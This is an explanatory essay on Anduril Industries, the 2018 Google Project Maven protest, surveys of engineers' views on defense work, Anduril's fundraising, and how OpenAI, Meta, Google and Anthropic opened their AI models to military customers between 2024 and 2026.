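# Anduril Industries and Silicon Valley's turn toward defense work

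## Anduril and the Google protest of 2018

Anduril Industries is an American company that builds drones, surveillance towers and weapons, and the software that connects them. Technology entrepreneurs and investors founded it in 2017. It is based in Southern California, but its founders and first investors came largely from Silicon Valley, the technology industry centered on the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2018, employee protests led Google to give up an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon. Eight years later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, listed OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that had accepted similar terms. By then Anduril had become a large military supplier. In March 2026,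 the Army announced a contract with it that could reach $20 billion over five to ten years, according to Mathews (2026).

Anduril may have made defense work acceptable in the technology industry, or it may have profited as such work became acceptable for other reasons. The answer depends largely on the industry's attitude in 2018. If most companies and engineers refused defense work then, someone had to change many minds, but if most were already willing, Anduril had less to change.

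### The company

Anduril's best-known founder, Palmer Luckey, developed a virtual reality headset as a teenager and sold his company, Oculus, to Facebook for more than $2 billion. He lost his job at Facebook after a controversy over a donation to a group that campaigned against Hillary Clinton. By then he had met Trae Stephens, a former intelligence official, at a 2016 retreat hosted by the investor Peter Thiel. Stephens worked at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, and had earlier worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by Thiel that sells to spy agencies and the military. According to The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters* (2019), another Founders Fund partner provided the seed money, Stephens became chair, and Brian Schimpf, Palantir's former director of engineering, became chief executive. Built In's *Anduril’s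 AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* lists two more founders: Matt Grimm, also from Palantir, and Joseph Chen, from Oculus.

Anduril's first work was on the Mexican border. It mounted cameras and sensors on 30-foot poles two miles apart, and trained software on public data to tell a person from a tumbleweed. Little of the hardware was new; Quartz reported that Anduril assembled it from consumer technology. A ten-week test in Texas led to 55 arrests, and a trial near San Diego led to ten interceptions in its first twelve days. The lasting part of the system was its software, Lattice, which merges readings from many sensors into one three-dimensional picture of an area, marks what seems relevant and sends that to people in the field. Anduril also uses Lattice to direct drones and other machines.

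Luckey has long attacked "cost-plus" contracts, under which the government repays a supplier's costs and adds a profit, leaving the supplier little reason to finish cheaply or early. Anduril instead develops products with its own money before any contract exists, then offers them for sale and takes the loss if nobody buys. This approach requires patient investors and a customer willing to buy from a newcomer.

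In 2015, before Anduril existed, the Pentagon opened an office in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, to buy commercial technology. The office became the Defense Innovation Unit. Luckey told a trade publication that he did not think he would have started Anduril without the work of the unit's former director, Raj Shah, and others who had shown that a Silicon Valley company could get a product into military use.

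### How Silicon Valley and the Pentagon drew apart

The Pentagon was also trying to recover its earlier ties to Silicon Valley. Military money had turned the orchards south of San Francisco into an electronics industry. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, made silicon parts under defense contracts, and the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early work on computing and the internet.

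The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* dates the break between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon to the 1990s. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, invited about two dozen executives of arms makers to dinner and told them to plan for deep and lasting cuts. The industry merged until five "prime contractors", including Lockheed Martin and RTX, dominated it. Meanwhile, young technology companies were turning to consumers. Even after the dot-com crash, the founders of social networks and cloud services made too much money from private customers to bother with the Pentagon's paperwork.

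Silicon Valley and Washington also distrusted each other. Bay Area suspicion of the military went back to Vietnam, and the Iraq war deepened it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed that the government had broken into technology companies' systems to spy on people. A few years later Apple refused to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone for the FBI, and some in Washington took this as proof that the industry put profit before the country's defense.

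It is hard to say how much of the estrangement was a matter of principle. Rachel Olney titled a January 2019 essay *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral*, and the order of events gives that view some support, since companies had drifted toward consumer business well before Snowden gave them a grievance. But a grievance can persist after business conditions change, and in 2018 Google's management found that thousands of its employees held one.

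### The Maven protest

Project Maven grew out of a proposal by Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, to use AI to analyze drone video. A colleague paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a particular object came into view. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) reports that special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the early tool at first, and that more than half of its detections were still wrong after they began to find uses for it.

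Google joined on an 18-month contract (Aiken, Kagan and Page, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, 2020). The Intercept reported in March 2018 that a team at the company was developing image recognition to help analysts interpret footage from the military's 1,100 drones and better target strikes against the Islamic State.

By early April a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was circulating inside the company. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the signers wrote. They asked Google to leave Maven and to promise never to build warfare technology. Their case was largely about Google in particular. They expected management to object that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part, but argued, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018), that this did not make the contract any less risky for Google, whose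 history, motto ("Don't Be Evil") and reach into billions of lives set it apart.

By mid-May, more than 4,000 employees had signed and about a dozen had resigned, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. It also reported that the pressure seemed to have had little effect, since management was still defending the contract.

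Management gave in at the start of June and announced that it would let the contract lapse. On June 7 it published a set of AI principles, in which Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The promise stayed on its website until February 2025. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The main criticism was that the pledge was vague, as in Kelleher's (2018) *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

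In October Google also dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion to run much of the Pentagon's computing in the cloud. The withdrawal was partly a second moral stand, as people often remember it, but Google also had practical reasons. In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, the company said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold. A spokesman told Bloomberg, in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (2018), that Google would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had been willing to divide it among several suppliers. Edwards (2018) reported that Aileen Black, a Google executive, said the same week that the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts divided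 in that way.

Maven continued after the protest. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir built the project's main platform, the Maven Smart System, when its Pentagon business seemed to be winding down. One participant told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". According to Kraus, Microsoft and Amazon "were happy to take" Google's place.

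Anduril was in this group too. Documents obtained by The Intercept show that it began work on Maven in 2018, the year in which Luckey and Stephens criticized Google in a newspaper column for leaving the project. Anduril was to use Lattice to give soldiers a virtual view of the front line, with potential targets marked, and it had finished the first phase by March 2019. The protest does not seem to have hurt its hiring, since it listed Google among the companies from which it had recruited engineers in a paper for the government. Still, Anduril was a young company and one of several suppliers, so Maven would very probably have survived without it.

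### How wide the refusal was

The 4,000 signatures were a remarkable number for an internal petition, but they came from about 6% of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which then had roughly 70,000 employees. The petition doesn't show what the other 94% thought. Some may have agreed but feared for their jobs, and others may have welcomed the contract. Two research groups later tried to find out how technology workers in general felt.

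Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked people with AI skills at American companies whether they felt negative, neutral or positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. Of those who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Responses from the West Coast and the East Coast did not differ significantly, which weakens the idea that aversion to such work is specifically Californian.

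The purpose of the work mattered a great deal. Each respondent read about one of several hypothetical contracts and said how willing they would be to work on it. 86% were willing to work on a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, compared with 42% for augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat. The most common response to the battlefield projects was to try to avoid them. The headset project resembled a real $480 million Army contract that Microsoft took in 2018, which drew protests from its own staff.

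The RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, ran a larger survey in 2021, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. It collected 1,178 responses from software engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defense contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision, according to CSET's later comparison of the two surveys. iHLS's *AI for Military Uses* reports that about a third of respondents from the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. It also repeats RAND's main conclusion that no "unbridgeable divide" appeared to exist.

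Few people answered either survey. RAND's response rate was 1.1%, which implies that about 107,000 people were invited. The published figures for CSET's survey conflict. The later comparison dates it to 2019 and gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%. The original report is the better source and describes the fieldwork in detail. It describes two focus groups in late 2019, then emails to about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, which drew 160 replies, or 4%.

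A result with a low response rate can still be right, but it relies on the assumption that the people who answered think like the people who did not. If 96 of every 100 people don't reply, the 38% who were positive amount to about 1.5% of those invited, and the true share could in principle be almost anything. RAND's larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because more answers reduce random error (roughly eight percentage points either way for CSET's main question) but not the bias from who chose to reply. RAND told recipients in its invitation that the Pentagon's own AI center was paying for the study. An engineer who disliked the military might have deleted the message or welcomed the chance to object, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

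To check whether the subject deterred people from responding, CSET sent some of them an invitation that didn't mention defense or security. The response rate barely changed, which suggests that it didn't. Respondents also resembled the wider group in location and size of employer. Aiken and colleagues still call their results "only a first step". The contrast between disaster relief and combat is probably more reliable than the overall percentages because it compares respondents with one another, though only 19 to 27 people read each version of the contract. I would not quote 38% as the share of the industry that favored Pentagon work, but the surveys make it hard to believe that willing engineers were rare.

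Contracts are stronger evidence, at least of what executives wanted. In October 2018, the month Google dropped its bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud computing contract, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly committed the company to military work. He said Microsoft owed support to those who defend the country and could better influence how new technology was used by taking part. Some employees asked Microsoft to withdraw its own bid, but it refused and won the contract a year later. Amazon also continued to bid, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2019 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

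The anthropologist Roberto González has used such contracts to argue that Silicon Valley's reluctance was largely a myth. He found that large technology firms won military and intelligence contracts with combined ceilings of at least $53 billion between 2019 and 2022. A ceiling is the most an agency may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far lower. The total also reflects decisions by a few very large companies, and much of what they sell the government is computing capacity, which an engineer might supply without the qualms a targeting system would raise. But Aiken and colleagues note that Jack Poulson had reached a similar conclusion in 2020. He examined federal contracting data for 2016 to 2020 and found no systematic divide between Silicon Valley and Washington.

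This evidence describes the industry before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the boom in AI chatbots, or in their first months. As a baseline, it puts Google's management in the minority among its large competitors, and even Google was refusing only some kinds of military work. The Daily Beast's *Palmer Luckey’s Secretive Defense Company Is Booming Under Trump* described Anduril in 2019 as picking up jobs that some technology companies would not take. Such jobs existed in border surveillance and especially in weapons, where the engineers in both surveys were most uneasy, but they were a much smaller field than military business as a whole.

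## Anduril's public case for defense work and the investors it drew, 2018 to 2026

On August 8, 2018, two months after Google gave up Project Maven, Palmer Luckey and Trae Stephens argued in the Washington Post that Silicon Valley should stop ostracizing the military. They wrote that the United States needed to keep its lead in technologies such as AI, and that companies that wanted peace should stand with the armed forces. Luckey was blunter in a short notice on his own website, *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*. He told the industry that it would often have to pick sides, and asked readers which side they would choose.

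Anduril later took its case to other audiences. *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (Stephens, 2022) summarized the company's mission document of the same name for War on the Rocks, a national security website. Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, testified to Congress in 2023, and Christian Brose, the chief strategy officer, in 2024. Luckey and Stephens had written the op-ed for people who thought military work might be wrong, but Schimpf (2023), in *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, told a House subcommittee that people now debated only how the military should get innovation, no longer whether or why it needed it.

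Anduril's case for defense work rests on four claims: that rivals will build military AI regardless of what American engineers do, that people who refuse to work on it lose their say in how it is used, that strong weapons prevent wars, and that bad purchasing holds the American military back more than a lack of technology does. An engineer could accept the last claim and still refuse to do defense work.

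### The argument with Silicon Valley

Stephens wrote in 2022 that China and Russia had built weapons specifically to neutralize America's, and that China won the Pentagon's simulated wars against the United States. He cited a Pentagon official's estimate that the United States took an average of 16 years to turn an idea into a working capability, while China took less than seven.

Scientific American's *How Google Could Help End War* makes the usual objection, that such weapons research endangers American security by triggering arms races. If so, what rivals build depends partly on what Americans build. In *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, Brose (2024) gave what amounts to Anduril's reply, arguing that China's buildup is already under way and draws on a huge manufacturing base, including an estimated 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity. American restraint would not undo that.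 But ships and factories are poor evidence about AI weapons, where each country may well be reacting to the other. The signers of the Maven letter had also pointed out that even if someone in America must build such weapons, it doesn't follow that Google must.

Luckey also questioned the objectors' motives. In an interview with Fortune (2022), he called ideological reasons for avoiding defense "a smoke screen" for companies that feared losing Chinese customers and capital. This may be true of some executives, but it hardly explains why Google employees signed the letter, since they had no Chinese sales of their own to protect.

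The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno made the argument about influence three weeks after the op-ed, in a passage that Currier (2018) reproduced in *AI Ethics*. Moreno warned scientists that if they did not insist on safeguards in their work, someone else would choose them, perhaps in a form the scientists disliked. But a supplier can give advice and still leave the decision to the customer. Google's employees won a written ban on AI weapons by refusing to take part, though the ban applied only to Google.

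Anduril's promise of influence to engineers is odd, because its leaders are wary of suppliers who set limits on how the military uses their products. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *Silicon Valley and Washington Must Build Together*, Stephens (2026) described the dispute as a flash point in a "cold war" between the tech industry and Washington. The headline summary warned of both a broken bureaucracy and "an unelected tyranny of technologists". If elected governments should decide how the military uses a product, its makers can still shape the design. That is a reasonable division of labor, but it offers a hesitant engineer less influence than Moreno did.

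The deterrence claim matters most morally, because it lets a weapons maker say that its weapons will prevent killing. "Only superior military technology can credibly deter war," Stephens wrote in 2022. Brose's version, two years later, focused on quantity. He told Congress that the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of war with China, and that Ukraine had used up a decade's production of American tactical weapons in a few months. The 2024 budget request included only 34 Tomahawk missiles and 118 long-range anti-ship missiles. Brose wanted the Pentagon to buy far larger numbers of cheap, autonomous weapons alongside the "exquisite" ones it already buys.

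Cheap uncrewed weapons could deter attacks on America, but they could also make it easier for America to start a fight, since it would risk less. Nobody can settle which effect is stronger by counting wars that did not happen, and the recent record is discouraging. The United States had the world's best-equipped military when it fought its wars after September 11, 2001, but according to Scientific American, those wars worsened the militancy they were supposed to end. In *Our Duties as Defense Technologists*, Lonsdale is proud of helping build Palantir's first products, but he puts the cost of those wars at about $8 trillion and concedes that the public is confused about what they accomplished.

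Anduril answers that it has wars between major powers in mind. Luckey went to Ukraine a few weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion to train soldiers on new equipment. In a speech in Taipei, Luckey (2025) urged Taiwan to use its strength in technology to build weapons before it faced an invasion. The war in Ukraine shows how much new weapons matter once fighting has begun, but we can only guess whether more of them would have prevented the invasion.

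### The argument with the Pentagon

In its 2022 mission document, Anduril blamed the military's technological decline largely on rules that Robert McNamara introduced as defense secretary in the early 1960s. According to Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), the company argued that McNamara valued predictability because he did not expect the Soviet Union to out-innovate the United States. Arms makers learned to wait for detailed specifications and bill for their hours. Stephens wrote that they spent 1% to 4% of revenue on their own research, compared with 10% to 20% at major technology companies, and that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts had a single bidder.

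Schimpf asked Congress for competitions between working products instead of written proposals. He said the winner should get a meaningful contract immediately, and the Pentagon should often reopen large programs to new bidders. Money for prototypes had never been easier to get, he said, but it was difficult to move from a prototype to production.

Brose contrasted an air-launched cruise missile, which the Pentagon bought at a rate of 525 a year for $1.35 million each, with electric cars, which one Tesla factory built at a rate of 4,000 to 5,000 a week for $37,000 each. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because Tesla sells to millions of people while the missile's maker depends on orders from one government and a few allies, and small orders are one reason for high prices. Brose's main point is still valid, since engineers have to design a weapon for mass production from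 the start and can't make it suitable later.

Acquisition Talk, a blog on defense purchasing, liked much of the document but noted that Anduril blamed McNamara's budgeting system without proposing more flexible budgets, which would let officials move money quickly from a failing project to a promising one. Anduril also stood to gain from its proposals that the Pentagon award large contracts to software companies and weigh the costs of demanding rights over suppliers' software. It did suggest that open technical standards could keep the government from depending on one supplier. But the Army contract of March 2026, which could run for ten years, looks little like the frequent competition Schimpf had recommended.

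Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the habits of venture capital are spreading into military affairs, where they can weaken the caution and restraint that the use of force requires. Venture capital funds make most of their money from a few companies that grow extremely fast, so they reward speed, bold promises and a tolerance for failure. Stephens's article lends her argument some support. He praised the software industry's practice of releasing a basic product as soon as possible "and seeing where it fails", and expected defense companies to make deployment part of development. A targeting system that fails in use may kill soldiers or bystanders.

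Anduril can reply that old weapons programs also fail, but more slowly and at public expense. The company pays for development itself, and in the contests Schimpf described, the Pentagon would see a product work before buying it in quantity. These practices protect taxpayers fairly well but do less for people near the battlefield, and they do not address Schwarz's worry about investors who need military sales to keep growing.

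Anduril's claims about mass production can now be tested, but it is too early to call the idea a success or a failure. The company used money from its 2024 funding round to plan a factory that, according to TWZ's *“Hyperscale” Weapons Factory Vision Outlined By Anduril*, would make huge numbers of drones, undersea vehicles and other weapons. The plant, Arsenal-1 in Ohio, began production in July 2026. Salley (2026), in *Anduril says Wall Street is next*, reports that the company's Ohio workforce had passed 300 by October, compared with a state projection of 4,008 by 2035.

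### Recruiting engineers

Anduril told applicants from the first interview that it made weapons, which was practical as well as honest, because people likely to organize a protest would mostly turn the job down. Google had hired its engineers to work on things like search and email before it took on Maven. Anduril later joked about its reputation in a recruiting campaign with the slogan "Don't Work at Anduril".

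Anduril offered people who wanted to do defense work a sense of purpose and quick results. Stephens invited engineers looking for "a higher purpose than building photo filters". Schimpf told Congress that Anduril's systems could reach mass production within 18 to 24 months, so an engineer might see several products in use in the time a traditional program took to deliver one.

Anduril also offered its employees shares. Employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares for years, but Anduril has held several sales that let them do so. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) describes the sale that opened in October 2026, in which current and former staff in 16 countries could sell up to about $1.3 billion of stock at $94.80 a share. Earlier sales had covered only staff in the United States, Britain and Australia.

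Anduril said in January 2026 that its workforce had doubled during the previous year. To grow that fast, it needed only enough willing people to fill its own jobs and did not have to persuade Silicon Valley as a whole to support defense work.

Luckey gave the war in Ukraine much of the credit for changing other people's minds about defense work. He told Fortune in 2022 that friends in Silicon Valley had criticized his work until the invasion, and that people who had thought he was evil then contacted him to say they had been wrong. He also feared that opinion would turn back once attention moved elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril, also credits the Covid pandemic, which exposed how little America could manufacture. Both had good reason to credit the company's arguments, so it is significant that they pointed to events.

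### Why investors had stayed away

Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Anduril Raises $5 Billion Series H At $61 Billion Valuation* that Schimpf recalled defense attracting little venture investment when Anduril began in 2017. The reasons were mostly commercial. A new weapons company had one important customer at home, which could take years to go from a successful test to a large order. A typical venture fund has about ten years to return its investors' money, and a start-up can run out of cash while waiting for an order. Some funds had also promised the pension funds and universities that invested in them not to invest in weapons.

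Few successes offset these risks. Stephens counted two in recent decades, SpaceX and Palantir, and noted that both had to sue their own customers for a fair chance at big contracts. According to Fortune (2026), he spent three years at Founders Fund looking for a defense company worth backing, found none and helped start Anduril.

Anduril had won 24 contracts by July 2021, according to an article that C3 AI (2021) republished. The latest was a five-year deal worth up to $99 million to protect American bases from drones. Mezha's *Defense company Anduril raises $2.5 billion in investment at $30.5 billion valuation* reports that Anduril's revenue doubled in 2024 to about $1 billion. It more than doubled again in 2025, to $2.2 billion. Anduril had thus shown that a start-up could get from prototype to production, but the gap between the two remained for others, which might lack its money and connections.

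### What investors paid

The figures up to 2024 in the table come from Sacra, an investment research site.

| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Series D | $450 million | About $4.7 billion |
| December 2022 | Series E | $1.48 billion | $8.5 billion |
| August 2024 | Series F | $1.5 billion | $14 billion |
| June 2025 | Series G | $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H | $5 billion | $61 billion |
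| July 2026 | Talks on a new round | Not known | About $100 billion |
| October 2026 | Employee share sale | Up to about $1.3 billion | About $90 billion |

Anduril raised about $10.9 billion in these five completed rounds, more than two-thirds of it since June 2025, so most of the money came after the company had large sales and after the invasion of Ukraine. But investors already valued Anduril at several billion dollars in 2021, so the war cannot be the only reason for their interest.

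Founders Fund led the 2025 round with $1 billion, its largest investment ever, according to Mathews (2025) in *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation*. Stephens is a partner there as well as Anduril's chair, so the fund was judging the company's value as an insider. However, demand for the shares was more than eight times the supply. Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led the next round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026).

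The July talks do not seem to have led to a round at $100 billion. Jeans and Wang (2026), in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*, wrote that the terms were still changing, and that one idea was for investors to commit in advance to a second stage at a higher price if Anduril met certain financial targets. The employee sale followed in October at a valuation of about $90 billion, which Anduril confirmed. It gave the company no new capital because staff were selling shares they already owned. In November its chief business officer, Matt Steckman, said it hoped to go public within two years, but it had filed nothing with the regulator.

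The $30.5 billion valuation was about 30 times the previous year's revenue and the $61 billion valuation about 28 times, so the price had risen roughly in line with sales. The October valuation was about 41 times 2025 revenue, though sales had probably grown a good deal by then. Lockheed Martin, with much larger sales, was worth $130 billion in July. Investors were paying for growth that Anduril had yet to deliver, and Steckman said the company wanted a larger share of Pentagon spending. Jeans and Wang also linked investors' enthusiasm to the American conflict with Iran, which is awkward for a company that presents its products as a way to prevent wars.

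### Money for the rest of the sector

Other defense start-ups benefited too. Andreessen Horowitz said in 2023 that it would invest $500 million in defense and other companies it considered important to the country. In August 2024 Y Combinator, the best-known training program for start-ups, backed its first defense company, a maker of cruise missiles. Noema's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* treats Y Combinator's growing interest as a small-scale version of a change across the industry. PitchBook, a financial data company, put venture investment in defense tech at about $27 billion in 2024 and $49 billion in 2025.

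Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gives a much smaller total of $9.6 billion for 2025, which it calls a record, and $14.6 billion for the first five months of 2026. Both series show rapid growth, but they must measure different things, because PitchBook's figure for 2024 alone is almost three times Tech Times' figure for 2025.

Much of the difference probably comes from companies with both military and civilian customers. A narrow count covers firms that mainly make drones, weapons and military software, while a broad one can also include rockets, satellites, cybersecurity, computer chips and general AI. A single large investment in any of these broader fields can add billions to the total. Totals also depend on whether they include loans and sales of existing shares.

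Anduril's share of defense tech investment depends on how the sector is defined. If both totals include its $2.5 billion round, the company received about 26% of the sector's money in 2025 by the narrow count and 5% by PitchBook's. In the first five months of 2026, its share of the narrow total was about 34%. A rising total for "defense tech" can therefore partly reflect investors' enthusiasm for one company, or for businesses that rarely make weapons. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Stephens was not especially bullish about the sector.

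## How AI companies opened their models to the military, 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all had published rules barring some or all military use of their AI models. Within thirteen months, each had loosened its rules or made exceptions to them. Anduril had a visible role in only some of these changes.

### The first bans to go

OpenAI moved first. On January 10, 2024, it removed "military and warfare" from the list of forbidden uses in its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. The policy still told customers not to harm people or to develop or use weapons. Anduril had no known part in the change, which OpenAI first explained as an effort to make its rules clearer. At Davos a few days later, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the old wording had amounted to a blanket prohibition. Many people thought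 it ruled out work that OpenAI wanted to do, she said, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency.

The new rule excluded harmful uses rather than military customers, which opened up plenty of business because much of an army's work hurts nobody. It also left the difficult question of whether a model could help cause harm indirectly, for example by summarizing intelligence for the officer who picks a target.

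Meta followed on November 4, 2024. Anyone can download its Llama models, but its terms barred their use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. Meta kept the ban for the general public but exempted American national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, named more than a dozen companies that would bring Llama to the government, including Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. He argued that the world would settle on a set of open models and that America should want them to be American. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version of Llama. Meta could not control a model once people had downloaded it, so the ban had mainly restrained those willing to follow it, including American contractors.

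Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic said it would supply its Claude models to American intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir and Amazon, on systems cleared for secret information. It had prepared for this in June 2024 by allowing selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on domestic surveillance. The partners said Claude could help officials work through large amounts of data quickly. Anduril was not part of the arrangement.

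### OpenAI's partnership with Anduril

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes weapons. OpenAI didn't have to change its usage policy to do this, because it had removed its ban on military use that January.

The partnership between Anduril and OpenAI concerned defense against drones. Small drones are cheap enough to send in large numbers, and a soldier guarding a base may have only seconds to decide whether an object on a screen is a bird, a hobbyist's drone or an attack. Anduril already sold sensors and interceptors for this job, linked by its Lattice software. In the announcement, reprinted by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, the companies said they would explore how OpenAI's models could combine urgent data, reduce the work of human operators and give them a clearer picture of events. Large language models are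 slow by the standards of air defense, so they would probably help people interpret and rank threats while faster software continued to do the tracking.

Anduril mainly contributed data. The companies planned to train the models on its library of drone threats and operations, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* also described as central to the project. A model trained mostly on public text has had very little exposure to military sensor data from attacks. Anduril had records that OpenAI could not easily have bought elsewhere, but it would have struggled to build a model comparable to OpenAI's.

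The companies' stated limits on the project were loose. It was to focus on systems that counter drones, and OpenAI told reporters that the project complied with the policy against using its technology to harm others. In the announcement, the companies also promised "robust oversight" and protocols emphasizing trust and accountability, but they did not describe those protocols or name anyone who would enforce them.

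OpenAI employees raised objections on internal forums the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on messages seen by the Washington Post, reports that they asked for more openness and doubted that the technology would stay limited to drones. Some asked how OpenAI would prevent its use against aircraft with people aboard. They had grounds for asking, because the companies' announcement had listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats to American forces. One employee accused management of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Other employees supported the deal.

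Management replied that the work was purely defensive, that democratically elected governments needed access to the best technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Luckey and Stephens had made much the same case to Google's engineers in 2018. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies, which is a fair objection to an argument based on who will use the technology. The Decoder adds that the line between defense and offense is blurry and that Anduril was also developing drones capable of lethal attacks. A model trained to recognize hostile drones for a defender could also be useful to an attacker. Still, shooting down an uncrewed aircraft headed for a barracks is among the easiest kinds of military work to defend, and OpenAI did not call off the deal.

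Two years later there is little public evidence of what the partnership has produced. The companies had announced no price, customer or delivery date, so outsiders have nothing to measure it against. OpenAI did its larger military business directly with the Pentagon, which gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. A month later the Pentagon signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

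### Google drops its weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance with promises of human oversight, due diligence, and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together.

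Anduril had no known role here either. Some of Google's staff still objected to its military work, and DeepMind employees had signed a letter against it only the summer before. But Google had dropped the part of its rules that employees could most easily hold it to, the promise not to build weapons. It is easier to tell whether a company has built a weapon than whether its oversight was "appropriate", which is a matter of opinion and usually judged by the company itself.

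### Meta's headset partnership with Anduril

Meta had already let contractors use Llama, and in May 2025 it agreed to build headsets with Anduril for soldiers to wear in combat. Bort (2025), in *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*, reported that the work was part of an Army contract that Anduril had taken over from Microsoft.

Microsoft's work on that contract began with a $480 million award in 2018, which its employees protested. In 2021 it won a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Its headset was a military version of HoloLens, which places digital images over the wearer's view. Soldiers who tested it complained of headaches and nausea, and the Army kept sending it back for changes. In February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril announced that Anduril would take charge and Microsoft would stay on to provide cloud computing. The Army now calls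 the program Soldier Borne Mission Command.

Anduril calls its line of headsets EagleEye. They are meant to show a soldier a map, the positions of friendly troops, drone video and warnings of possible threats, and to let the soldier direct drones without looking down at a tablet. Lattice supplies the information. Meta contributes its AI models and display and sensing technology from Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division. Meta had spent many billions of dollars on that technology for consumers, so Anduril could adapt mature parts instead of paying to invent them. The companies said they were developing the products with private money, as Anduril usually does.

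The agreement also reconciled Luckey with Meta, which had bought his headset company and later pushed him out when it was still called Facebook. Relations had improved in 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg praised him in a magazine profile and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, publicly apologized for earlier remarks about him. Announcing the partnership, Luckey said he was glad to be working with Meta once again. TechCrunch, which first published Bort's article, called the deal a victory for him in its headline. It was a commercial victory because Anduril held the Army contract and Meta, whose revenue was well over a hundred times Anduril's, joined as its supplier.

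The headset project has produced more visible results than the drone project. In September 2025 the Army awarded Anduril $159 million to develop a prototype. Anduril displayed its EagleEye headset the following month and planned to give the Army about 100 units for testing in 2026. But the Army also paid a start-up called Rivet to develop a competing design. Rivet was still promoting its glasses in October 2026, according to *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier giving orders to an AI agent that commands robots and drones. There is little public evidence so far that either company's headset has gone into regular use.

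### Anthropic's refusal

By the summer of 2025 the leading AI companies were all willing to work for the Pentagon, and the argument shifted to the terms of that work. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract that July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its restrictions for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

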